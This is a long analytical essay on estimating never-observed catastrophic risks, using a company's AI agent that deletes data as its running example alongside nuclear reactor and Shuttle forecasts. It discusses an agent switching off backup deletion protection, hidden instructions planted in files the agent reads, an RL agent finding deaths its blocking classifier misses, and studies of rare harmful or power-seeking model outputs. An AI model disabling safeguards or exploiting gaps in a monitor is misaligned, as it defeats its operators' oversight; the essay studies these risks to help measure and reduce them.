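*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) shows that, for a large sample size n, the Good-Turing estimate has a mean squared error of at most about 0.62/n for any distribution, and that no estimator can guarantee less than 0.25/n. For the 40 incidents, the square root of the first bound gives a typical error of up to about 12 percentage points, so the 17.5% estimate is rough but usable.

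For the million actions, the same bound allows a typical error of about 8 in 10,000, over a hundred times the estimate of 7 in a million. The actual error is probably much smaller, since a count of 7 rare events usually varies by only 2 or 3. But the bound is useless here because it limits the absolute error, and estimating a very small probability requires a limit on the relative error, such as "within 20% of the true value".

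*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no estimator of the missing mass, the total probability of outcomes absent from the sample, can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution. There is a positive number ε and an infinite sequence of increasing sample sizes such that, for every estimator, some distribution makes the relative error exceed ε with probability greater than ε at each of those sizes. For that distribution, collecting more data does not bring the probability of such an error down to zero.

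The proof starts from a geometric distribution, in which the kinds have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Mossel and Ohannessian leave the first kind unchanged and split each later probability between two kinds, giving one a quarter of it and the other three quarters. Which one gets more is a hidden choice, made separately for each pair.

Suppose a sample contains every kind up to and including the first member of some pair, and nothing beyond. The missing mass is then the probability of the second member plus that of everything after the pair. If the pair's total probability is u, everything after it also has probability u, so the missing mass is 1.75u if the second member has three quarters of the pair's probability and 1.25u if it has one quarter. The sample can be identical in both cases, and an estimator must then return the same number, which is off by at least a sixth of the true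 value in one of them. For the sample sizes in the theorem, such a sample occurs with a probability of at least 2 in 10,000, no matter how far down the list the pair is. Mossel and Ohannessian go through the pairs in order and choose, for each, a split on which the given estimator fails. This produces a single distribution on which it fails at every one of the sample sizes.

The theorem rules out an estimator that is certain to become accurate eventually, but it does not show that estimates are usually off by large factors. An error of a sixth on a few samples in 10,000 would not matter to a company that wants to know whether a risk is nearer to one in a million or one in a thousand.

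It also does not rule out estimators that work on some distributions. Ben-Hamou and colleagues showed that the relative error of Good-Turing shrinks to zero if the expected number of kinds seen once keeps growing with the sample. This happens with heavy-tailed distributions, in which many rare kinds together have a good deal of probability. One example is a power law, where a kind's probability falls as a power of its rank. It does not happen with geometric distributions, where the number of kinds seen once stays about the same as the sample grows, so its random variation never averages out. Mossel and Ohannessian show that if one knows a distribution is plain geometric, one can still learn its missing mass by estimating its single parameter from the whole sample and calculating the missing mass from that.

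The company therefore has to assume a structure for its incidents and defend the choice, because the 40 incidents don't settle it. Seven kinds seen once fit a power law with α = 7/12, but they also fit a geometric distribution in which each kind is about 13% less common than the one before. The geometric distribution fits worse in one respect: mistaken deletions make up half of all incidents, and none of its kinds would be that common. In a log twice as long, the company would expect 10 or 11 kinds seen once under the power law, but still about 7 under the geometric distribution. To decide sooner, it could pool its log with those of similar firms, as long as they all sort incidents in the same way.

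People who build language models, like the designers of compression programs, could settle the same question by testing which method best predicted word sequences absent from the training text. Mossel and Ohannessian recount that an early Bayesian method did not work well because its prior had a light tail, while word frequencies have a heavy one. Later methods used the prior behind the two-parameter rule, and their results came close to those of Good-Turing. The company can run such tests only on minor incidents, so it has to assume that disasters follow the same pattern.

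### Rare facts and language model errors

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) uses Good-Turing to explain why language models produce falsehoods. It considers arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch on a given day, which nobody can work out from other facts. It assumes that the training data is flawless, that there is no prompt, and that, on average, all statements absent from the data are equally likely to be true. A calibrated model, which produces statements about as often as they occur in the kind of text it was trained on, has to give some probability to facts outside its training data. Nothing in that data distinguishes these facts from the far more numerous falsehoods, so the model will produce falsehoods at a rate close to the missing mass, or about the share of training facts that occur exactly once.

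Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derived this as a special case of a more general result that also covers prompts and the answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training data occur only once, we should expect a model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays after the first stage of training. They blame the persistence of such errors on tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid these errors by giving up calibration. They found that the answer depends on how much probability the model puts on statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. In the same framework, a model must innovate to produce falsehoods, and if it innovates, it will produce them with high probability. More training data alone does not prevent this as long as the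 model innovates.

An engineer can make a language model more truthful by moving its probability onto facts it has learned well. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) reports that deliberately miscalibrating a model in this way reduced its errors. The same treatment would be a mistake for a harm predictor, because the probability that a chatbot should not give to unseen statements corresponds to the probability that a harm predictor needs to reserve for unseen harms. A company that builds its predictor on a language model should check whether training against unsupported statements has also removed this reserve.

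### The catch-all hypothesis

A list of theories can be incomplete, just as a list of kinds of incident can, and an incomplete list of theories is harder to deal with. The earlier theories were that the backup store is locked and that it is fragile. A cautious analyst would add a third hypothesis, that neither is true, which philosophers of science call the catch-all hypothesis.

The analyst can give the catch-all a prior, say 5%, and divide the rest equally between the other two theories. The trouble comes with its likelihood, the probability of the clean log if neither listed theory is true. This is an average over theories that nobody has formulated, weighted by priors that nobody has assigned, so no one can compute it. All we know is that it lies between 0 and 1. If it is 0, the catch-all's posterior is 0, and if it is 1, the posterior is

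$$\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.475+0.475\times0.37} \approx 0.07$$

The probability of harm under the catch-all is just as uncertain. The unformulated theories include one under which nothing could go wrong until now and the next exposure destroys everything. If the analyst treats the catch-all as that theory alone, the predicted probability of a total loss on the next exposure is 7%, compared with 2.7 in a million under the two listed theories alone. A guardrail that acted on the 7% would stop the agent from doing anything with the backup credentials.

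Most of this range disappears if the company assumes that the exposures are independent and share one constant rate, even under theories nobody has formulated. As in conservative Bayesian inference, the worst case is then a single rate, here about 1 in 100,000, and the catch-all contributes less than 0.3 in a million per exposure. The assumption lowers the catch-all's maximum contribution by a factor of more than 200,000. An analyst who adds "5% for unknown unknowns" to a model should therefore say whether the unknown theories include ones in which the future differs from the past.

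Another response is to give up absolute probabilities and only compare the listed theories with each other. The odds between "fragile" and "locked" are 0.37 to 1 whatever the catch-all's likelihood is, because that likelihood cancels out. These odds are enough for a scientist choosing which theory to test next, but they don't give the company the probability of a loss, which it needs.

The company could instead use its record of past surprises. Schipper cites an argument by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin that people who have often become aware of new possibilities should infer that more remain. If three of the company's last ten incident explanations turned out to have missed the real cause, a prior of 5% for the catch-all looks too low. The company still can't use the record to determine a likelihood for the catch-all or to measure how dangerous the missing theory is.

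### Revising beliefs when the list grows

Once a new kind of incident has occurred, the company has to assign it a probability alongside the others. Bayes's rule does not cover this, because it redistributes probability among possibilities already on the list. In 2013, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a principle they called reverse Bayesianism. Under this principle, the company makes room for the new possibility by lowering every old probability by the same proportion, which keeps the ratios between the old ones the same.

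De Morgan's rule has this property. After 40 incidents, someone who started without a list gives a mistaken deletion a probability of 20/41 and each kind seen once 1/41. If the 41st incident is of a new kind, these become 20/42 and 1/42, and the ratio is still 20 to 1. Schipper proves that the two-parameter rule also has the property but that exchangeable partitions do not guarantee it. He also shows how such beliefs would appear in a person's choices. After 40 incidents, someone who follows De Morgan's rule and cares only about average winnings would pay up to one dollar for a bet that returns 41 dollars if the next incident is of a new kind. If they used the Good-Turing figure instead, they would pay a dollar for a bet that returns only 5.71 dollars. A manager who has no opinion about unknown kinds of incident may well be able to say whether they would take that bet.

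Karni and Vierø's original principle did not specify how much probability to set aside before the surprise, although they later extended their theory to people who expect to discover something new. In a more serious objection, the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argued in 2021 that rationality does not always require reverse Bayesianism, because becoming aware of a new possibility should sometimes change the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones. Schipper accepts that the principle can fail when a discovery changes the meaning of earlier events, or when learning that one type of opponent exists also gives a player evidence about the others. He replies that neither happens when someone samples objects under constant conditions.

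A company's incidents are not always like that. Suppose the 41st incident shows that an outsider has been hiding instructions in files that the agent reads. Some of the 20 deletions logged as mistakes may have been attacks, so the company has to sort its log again and can no longer rely on the old ratio of 20 to 1. Total loss may also be more likely than it seemed, because an attacker who can make the agent delete live data may try to make it delete the backups as well.

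## Extrapolating from near misses and milder events

The company has never had a total loss, but its agent has deleted live data by mistake 20 times. Each deletion was half of what a total loss requires. On their own, these near misses give the company no new information about how low the risk of a total loss is, though one might expect them to be more informative than the agent's uneventful actions.

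### Why 20 near misses do not lower the bound

Twenty mistaken deletions in a million actions is a rate of 2 in 100,000. None of the 20 led to a total loss, so by the rule of three, the probability of a total loss given a mistaken deletion is at most about 3/20. The product is

$$\frac{20}{1{,}000{,}000}\times\frac{3}{20} = \frac{3}{1{,}000{,}000}$$

This is the bound that the company already had from a million actions without a loss. The two bounds must agree because the number of near misses cancels. With 200 deletions, the first factor would be ten times as large and the second a tenth as large. The product also leaves out total losses that do not begin with a mistaken deletion of live data, which the direct bound includes.

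To get a lower figure, the company needs separate evidence about the step from deletion to total loss. Suppose it has restored its data from backup in 300 drills without a failure. If backups are as likely to work after a real deletion as in a drill, they fail at most 1% of the time, and the bound for this route falls to 2 in 10 million per action. That assumption would be wrong if the fault that deletes the live data can also damage the backups.

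Near misses are more useful for detecting change. If the next million actions included 60 mistaken deletions and the backups were just as reliable as before, the risk of a total loss by this route would have roughly tripled, whatever it was before. Before drawing that conclusion, the company would have to check that staff had not become better at reporting deletions.

### Reading a tail beyond its largest value

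Near misses can be more informative if each one has a measured size. Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, uses such sizes to estimate how often a quantity will exceed anything yet seen. The analyst chooses a threshold, fits a curve to how quickly the values above it thin out, and extends the curve past the largest observation to estimate the probability of a larger one. For a broad range of distributions, the largest of many independent values approximately follows one of three types of curve. The Gumbel type applies to tails that thin out roughly exponentially, the Fréchet type to heavier tails such as power laws, and the Weibull type to tails that stop at a maximum.

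The estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. Suppose the company has 1,280 gigabytes of live data, and that 10 of its 20 deletions destroyed more than 10 gigabytes and 5 destroyed more than 20. A power law and an exponential tail can both match these two counts exactly. Under the power law, the number of deletions above a given size halves each time the size doubles, so we would expect 0.08 deletions of all the live data per million actions. Under the exponential tail, the number halves with every additional 10 gigabytes, so we would expect fewer than $10^{-37}$ per million actions.

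More data and a shorter extrapolation narrow the gap. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, asked how surprising the size of the 11 September 2001 attacks was. Their database listed 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007, with the number of deaths in each. They removed the New York attack, which killed 2,749 people. The largest remaining event was the 2007 truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, which killed about 500. They then fitted several tail distributions to the deadlier attacks and repeated each fit on 10,000 random resamples of the data.

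| Tail | Chance that a deadly attack is this large | At least one, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law above 10 deaths | 2.7 in 100,000 | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, threshold also estimated | 3.5 in 100,000 | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 1.6 in 100,000 | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 0.9 in 100,000 | 11% | 6–17% |

Clauset and Woodard concluded that an attack of this size was not a statistical outlier. Their tests could not establish which model of the tail was right, but the models' estimates differ by only a factor of about three. They had roughly a thousand attacks in the tail and extrapolated to a value less than six times the largest attack left in the data.

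The intervals may still be too narrow. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, tested the method on simulated data where the true probability was known. In two of six set-ups, the 90% intervals contained the true probability only 64% and 71% of the time. They were also wary of the assumption that death tolls are independent draws from one unchanging distribution. Another published *Discussion* of the same paper (2014) points out that a forecaster in 1864 who relied on history alone would have expected no US president to be killed in office in the next 40 years, but three were.

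In Clauset and Woodard's forecast for 2012 to 2021, the number of attacks mattered more than the choice of tail model. They estimated a 4–12% chance of another attack this large if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, and 64–94% if there were 10,000.

### Forecasting a language model's worst answers

A language model's answer either contains dangerous instructions or does not, but some queries are more likely than others to produce such an answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures this probability for each query, as the share of answers that would be bad if the model were sampled many times. Two queries may both have produced only safe answers so far, but if one has a 1 in 100 chance of a bad answer and the other 1 in 10,000, the first is the nearer miss.

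They converted each probability p into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with p. They then assumed a Gumbel-type tail, in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line:

$$\ln P(\text{score} > \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a small evaluation set and extended it to the number of queries expected in deployment. The line implies that $-\ln p$ for the riskiest query shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose $-\ln p$ is 10 for the riskiest query in 100 (p is 1 in 22,000) and 8 for the riskiest in 1,000 (1 in 3,000). The factor is then 0.8, so the forecast for the riskiest query in 100,000 is $8 \times 0.8^2 = 5.12$, or a probability of about 1 in 170.

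For the misuse tests, a model wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out dangerous information on each of 19 chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues tested two Claude chat models from 2024 and their base models. They mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one fixed harmful sentence, because this takes a single pass through the model. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000, then compared each forecast with the actual worst query. In a second set of tests, they varied the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) and asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and moving its own weights elsewhere.

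The table converts the reported average errors from powers of ten into factors. The comparison method fits a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest.

| Forecast | Typical error, tail fit | Typical error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: probability for the riskiest query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a risk threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one bad output | 20 | 330 |
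| Misaligned choice: probability for the riskiest system prompt | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choice: share of prompts that trigger it | 11 | 12,500 |

These probabilities span many orders of magnitude, so a forecast that is off by a factor of 50 can still be useful. The forecast for the riskiest misuse query was within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when it used 900 queries to predict for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal curve. Errors for misaligned choices were small partly because some cases were easy. The typical error was a factor of 1.5 when no evaluation prompt had made the misaligned answer the more likely one.

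Jones and colleagues forecast the chance of at least one bad output in deployments of up to 500,000 queries, but they built the larger deployments by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries, so no new kind of query could appear. In a smaller test, they sampled real answers and checked them for a key term instead of using the fixed sentence. With up to 10,000 queries, the typical error was again a factor of about 1.5. When the riskiest query's probability of a bad output exceeded one half only in deployment, they had forecast this 75% of the time.

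### Measuring rare answers directly

The fixed sentence was a stand-in, since a model can phrase the same instructions in many ways. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to a query, in any wording. A single answer is a poor guide to that probability. The 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it produced its single most likely response, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 samples.

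To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that refuses less often. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. With q for the unsafe version's probability of an answer $x_i$ and p for the original's, the estimate from k samples is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

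where h is 1 if a judge model rates the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 samples are harmful and the unsafe version was 10,000 times as likely as the original to write each one. The estimate is then 2 in 100,000, a rate at which ordinary sampling would produce one harmful answer in 50,000. This method, importance sampling, matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, and any mistakes by the judge carry over into the estimate.

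Angell and colleagues then had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful queries, 7,725 in all. The paraphrases made the same harmful requests in other words, without any trick meant to get past a model's refusals. Rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one query, a model's probability of a harmful answer rose from about 1 in a million to 19%. They put 30% of the paraphrases in an evaluation set and 70% in a deployment set, and used the first to forecast the chance that at least one of n deployment queries would have a risk above a threshold τ:

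$$1 - F(\tau)^n$$

Here F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries at or below the threshold τ. They plot the forecasts against the actual results and call the approximation reliable, but give no figure for the error.

This is a weaker test of extrapolation than the one by Jones and colleagues. The deployment set was only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set. If the split was by paraphrase, as the description suggests, nearly every deployment query had a rewording of itself in the evaluation set. F comes directly from the evaluation queries, with no fitted tail, so it equals 1 for any threshold above the riskiest of them. The forecast is then zero for any n, which is the original problem. The study's main contribution is a better measurement for each query, which a tail fit could use.

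### When deployment contains a different kind of query

Both studies assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as evaluation queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when this assumption fails, and they note that attackers may adapt their queries to the model. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they tested it at most three orders of magnitude beyond the size of the evaluation set.

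A forecast can be wrong even when the evaluation and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a prompt type that occurs once in a hundred million queries and often makes a chat model comply with a request it should refuse. A million evaluation prompts would probably include none, while ten billion deployment prompts would include about a hundred. The fitted line reflects only the common prompts, so the forecast is too low.

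Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method of Jones and colleagues on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, they randomly split a set of prompts into 250 for evaluation and 2,050 for deployment, and the forecast was still too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude. They argue that if scores on common inputs carry little information about rare ones, no forecaster that sees only common inputs can do better. They propose training the model itself to make its tail easier to forecast.

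The company could apply the tail fit by replaying 1,000 logged jobs many times each on a copy of its servers and recording how often the agent tries to destroy the last backup. This would give an estimated risk for each job, even if most jobs never ended badly in any replay. The forecast would apply to more jobs of the same kinds, but not to the first job that contains hidden instructions from an attacker, or to a loss that begins with a faulty synchronisation program instead of the agent.

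### Learning from actions that a person blocked

A harm that somebody stops in time can also provide training data. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues tested this in *Trial without Error* (2017) on three Atari games, using reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. A person watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and blocked any action that was about to cause a catastrophe. A classifier trained on these decisions then took over the blocking. It had learned from examples of catastrophic actions even though no catastrophe had happened.

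The classifier worked for simple catastrophes. In Pong, the agent had to keep its paddle away from the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it had to avoid shooting its own barriers. The classifier prevented every catastrophe in both games, whereas agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 in each. Agents that received a large penalty but were not blocked continued to cause some catastrophes.

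In Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level. An agent can score more by dying at the right moment and repeating that level, so training rewarded any way of dying that the classifier missed. After 16 million frames, the agent found one by moving along the top of the screen to the corner and waiting for the Coyote, in a position that looked unlike the others. Saunders and colleagues corrected mistakes in the labels and retrained the classifier, which reduced deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

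The method also needs an agent that attempts catastrophes often. Saunders and colleagues calculate the labour as the time per label, times the number of actions per attempted catastrophe, times the number of attempts needed. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or a little over four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid catastrophes and attempted one only every 100,000 actions, the labelling would have taken 110 days.

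The company's agent is more like the second one. Its 100,000 exposures contain no total loss, so a person watching all of them might have had nothing to block. Even at the highest plausible rate given that record, 3 in 100,000, collecting 120 examples would take 4 million exposures.

The classifier predicts whether a person would have blocked the action, which is different from the probability that the action would cause harm. A cautious reviewer might block every deletion of a backup, even though most such deletions are harmless. To convert the classifier's output into a probability of harm, the company would need to know how many blocked actions would have ended in a loss, and blocking them prevents it from finding out.

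### The same scale or a different mechanism

Before using any of these methods, the company has to ask whether a total loss would be a more extreme value of something it already measures or would happen in a different way. A fitted tail can help only if the causes of the moderate events also produce the extreme one.

Measuring severity in gigabytes of deleted live data fails this test. The scale reaches its maximum when all the live data are gone, which is not a total loss if a backup survives. The power-law figure of 0.08 per million actions is therefore an estimate for the wrong event, however well the curve fits.

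The number of copies destroyed in each incident is a better measure. If one command can reach every backup, an incident that destroys two copies may differ from a total loss only in how far the command ran before someone stopped it. If the last copy is off site under separate credentials, destroying it requires another failure, and incidents that destroyed only the other copies do not show how often that failure occurs.

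The company can test a fitted tail by leaving its largest incidents out of the data and forecasting them from the rest, much as Clauset and Woodard removed the New York attack. It has a reason to reject the fit if the forecast is bad. Even a good forecast shows only that the largest incidents followed the same pattern as the smaller ones. To find out whether a total loss would follow it too, someone has to trace how the backups could be lost.

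## Building the estimate from a causal model

The company has never lost its live data and all its backups together, but it knows something about each step that would lead to that loss. The agent would have to delete live data by mistake, hold credentials that reach the backups, and get past the deletion protection, a setting in the backup store that blocks requests to delete copies. The company can estimate the probability of each step and combine the estimates.

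### Event trees, fault trees and structural causal models

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made this approach famous with its *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which relied on two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initial failure and branches at each safeguard, depending on whether the safeguard works or fails. A fault tree starts from the failure of one system and works back to the smaller failures that could cause it. With data on pumps, valves and human error, the NRC could estimate how often a whole system would fail even where it had no record of such a failure.

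In the company's event tree, one path ends in a total loss. The probability of that path is the product of the probabilities along it, each conditional on the steps before. With D for a mistaken deletion of live data, R for reachable backups and F for failed protection:

$$P(H) = P(D)\,P(R \mid D)\,P(F \mid D, R)$$

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken deletion of live data, per action | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | measured: 20 in 1,000,000 actions |
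| Backups reachable | 0.1 | measured for all actions, assumed to hold for mistaken deletions |
| Deletion protection fails | 0.05 | judged by the company's engineers |
| Product | 10⁻⁷ | |

That is one total loss in ten million actions, or a 9.5% chance of at least one in the next million. The tree assumes that an agent that deletes live data by mistake will also try to delete any backup it can reach, which pushes the estimate up. It also leaves out every other route to a total loss, which pushes the estimate down.

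Only the first factor is a direct measurement. A count of 20 typically varies by 4 or 5, so this factor is uncertain by about a quarter. The company should set the second factor by looking up how many of the 20 mistaken deletions happened in jobs with the backup credentials. If 10 of them did, the factor is 0.5 and the product is five times as high. The third factor could be wrong by much more, because it depends on what the engineers believe and how they were asked.

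The engineers could work out the 0.05 with a small fault tree. Suppose the protection is off 3% of the time because someone disabled it for maintenance and forgot to turn it back on, and 2% of the time a software fault lets the request through. Either is enough, so the protection fails with probability 1 − 0.97 × 0.98, or just under 0.05. When any one of several unlikely causes is enough, the total probability is close to the sum of their probabilities. When several independent failures are all necessary, their probabilities multiply, which is why a fault tree can produce a very low estimate.

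A structural causal model represents the same knowledge with equations. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* defines each observed variable in such a model as a function of other variables and unobserved factors, and the unobserved factors have a probability distribution. For the company, the last equation is H = D × R × F, so H equals 1 only if all three steps happen. To represent a planned change, the company replaces a single equation. To model giving every action the backup credentials, it sets R to 1 and leaves the other equations unchanged. The probability of a total loss then rises to 2 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.05, or one in a million per action.

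### When one cause defeats several safeguards

The formula requires the probability that the protection fails given that the agent has just deleted live data by mistake. The engineers' 0.05 is the protection's overall failure rate, which can be very different.

Suppose someone tells the agent to retire an old server "and everything that belongs to it". The agent misreads this as covering the live data and the backups, finds the protection in its way and switches it off. The deletion and the failed protection then have a common cause. If a share β of mistaken deletions come from such misreadings, and the protection fails at its usual rate in the others, its failure probability is

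$$\beta + (1-\beta)\times 0.05$$

If β is 0.47, this factor is 0.5 instead of 0.05. That raises the product from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶, and the chance of at least one total loss in the next million actions from 9.5% to 63%. Even a β of 0.05 would nearly double the original estimate. The log's clean record is too weak as evidence to show which rate is right, because it favours the lower one by only about 2.5 to 1.

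Nuclear engineers have run into this problem repeatedly. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, cites a 1966 assessment in which General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure in its reactors at one in a million per year, reasoning that each of three major subsystems would fail only once in a hundred years. The Fukushima nuclear complex in Japan had 13 backup diesel generators, and the 2011 tsunami disabled 12 of them at once. Raju calculates that if each generator had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, 12 would fail in the same year about once in 100 billion years.

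The company can look for common causes by listing what its safeguards share, such as an administrator, a password or a power supply. Here they share the agent. If its credentials allow it to change the protection setting, a misread instruction can defeat both safeguards. If only a person with separate credentials can change the setting, this particular β is close to zero.

### Missing branches and borrowed factors

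A tree gives no probability for a route to harm that its builders left out. The NRC conceded in 1975 that it could not prove it had considered every accident sequence, but it thought its systematic search was unlikely to have missed one that would change the overall risk much.

Later work found several gaps in the 1975 study. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a defence of the method by NRC staff, say that the study gave only a cursory analysis of a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975. Detailed fire models came later. In 1990, a French study showed that, under some conditions, a reactor could be about as likely to suffer core damage while shut down as at full power. This led the NRC to analyse shutdowns at two US plants. The NRC's 1990 study of five plants lists failures of coolant pump seals and dependencies between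 systems among the problems that analysts had recognised less well in 1975. Experience had also revealed new ways to recover from an accident, so not every omission made the old estimates too low.

Some omissions were deliberate. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a US advocacy group, objects that the industry's studies treat reactor pressure vessels as if they could not fail and ignore the pools that hold used fuel. The NRC had looked at both in 1975 and judged that they added little to the risk. The group also objects that the studies assume plants follow every safety rule, although plants report more than a thousand violations a year.

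The company's tree has obvious gaps. An attacker could steal an administrator's credentials, a faulty synchronisation job could copy an empty disk over every backup, or the storage provider could delete the account over an unpaid bill. If any one of these has a probability of 10⁻⁶ per action, it adds ten times as much to the estimate as everything in the tree combined.

Factors borrowed from another setting also introduce error. The engineers may have taken the 0.05 from tests in which human administrators tried to delete a backup once and gave up when the system refused. An agent may try again. If it makes five attempts, each with an independent 5% chance of success, it has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once, and the product becomes 4.5 × 10⁻⁷.

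Cross and Vesely describe a similar error in rocket engineering. In *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, they report that new launch vehicles have failed on early flights significantly more often than risk assessments predicted. The assessments typically describe a mature vehicle, after tests and flights have exposed many of its early faults. Cross and Vesely therefore estimate the risk of a first flight from the records of earlier vehicles. A company that has just replaced its agent's model should be wary of failure rates measured with the old one.

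### How reactor forecasts compare with experience

Before the *Reactor Safety Study*, the US government took its probability of a major reactor accident from a poll of experts. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the figure was around one in a million per reactor-year, and the Atomic Energy Commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact value.

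The 1975 study combined its trees into a probability of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year that a core would melt. By then, commercial reactors of the types it covered had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without a melt. By the rule of three, that record excluded only rates above 1.5% a year, 300 times the estimate. The NRC nevertheless put the uncertainty in the study's accident probabilities at a factor of about 5 in either direction. After a critical review, it announced that it did not regard the study's estimates of overall risk as reliable.

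| Basis | Core-damage accidents per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| *Reactor Safety Study*, core melt in US water-cooled reactors | 1 in 20,000 |
| Vendors' figures for three newer designs | 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 10 million |
| Raju's count: 8 accidents in 15,247 reactor-years | 1 in 1,906 |
| The same count with Fukushima as a single accident | 1 in 2,541 |
| Recent statistical estimates listed by Siu and colleagues | 1 in 500 to 1 in 10,000 |

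The world's reactors had accumulated 15,247 reactor-years by the end of 2012. At the 1975 rate, the expected number of accidents in that time would be 0.76, and the chance of six or more would be about 1 in 7,000.

This comparison is slightly unfair to the study, which covered water-cooled reactors of the types used in the United States. Three of the eight accidents, one at Chernobyl and two at Saint-Laurent in France, happened in other types. Siu and colleagues object to any pooling of reactors, because it treats them as exchangeable. Risk studies of US plants alone give rates that differ by more than a factor of ten, and operators have changed their plants over the years, partly in response to accidents. The rate of 1 in 500 comes from counting three Fukushima reactors as independent accidents, although the same tsunami struck all three.

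Raju mainly disputes the vendors' figures. Using a simple model and a uniform prior, he estimates a probability of 4 in 10²⁴ that the true rate is 1 in 10 million or less. He says the exact value depends on the model, but finds that even exponential improvements in safety or large differences between regions do little to support the vendors' figures. However, the record comes from older reactors, so it is evidence against a vendor's figure only to the extent that the new design shares their weaknesses. The case against the 1975 figure is weaker, but all the statistical estimates exceed it, by factors of 2 to 40.

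Estimates for the parts have proved more accurate than estimates of the total. Siu and colleagues report that component failure rates in earlier risk studies generally agreed with later operating experience, and that four of the five types of safety system compared also matched reasonably well. When early analysts used expert judgement to estimate the frequency of initial failures, their figures were too high. If the parts were about right and the total was too low, the most likely explanations are missing branches and common causes.

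### How Shuttle forecasts compare with experience

In January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 274 years and expected to lose one. In the Los Angeles Times article *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a NASA director gave the agency's pre-accident estimate as 1 in 10,000.

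NASA lost two of its 135 Shuttle flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights is 39% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

NASA later recalculated the risk of the early flights in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, using 30 years of flight experience and its latest risk model. The website collectSPACE gives the results as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's final flight. Those figures imply 2.6 expected losses in 25 flights. There was only one, but the chance of one or none was about 25%, so the record doesn't contradict the figures. If they are right, the engineers' estimate was also too low, by a factor of about ten.

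The Shuttle is weaker evidence against trees than the record of new launch vehicles that Cross and Vesely describe. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis contributed to the accident, so the managers' confidence did not come from a carefully built tree. For the new launch vehicles, engineers did carry out the analysis and still underestimated the early failures.

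### Ranking weaknesses when the total is wrong

Defenders of the method reply that its main use is to show where a system is weak. An official NRC history points out that the 1975 study named small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to meltdown risk. Both played a part in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which did much to restore the method's reputation.

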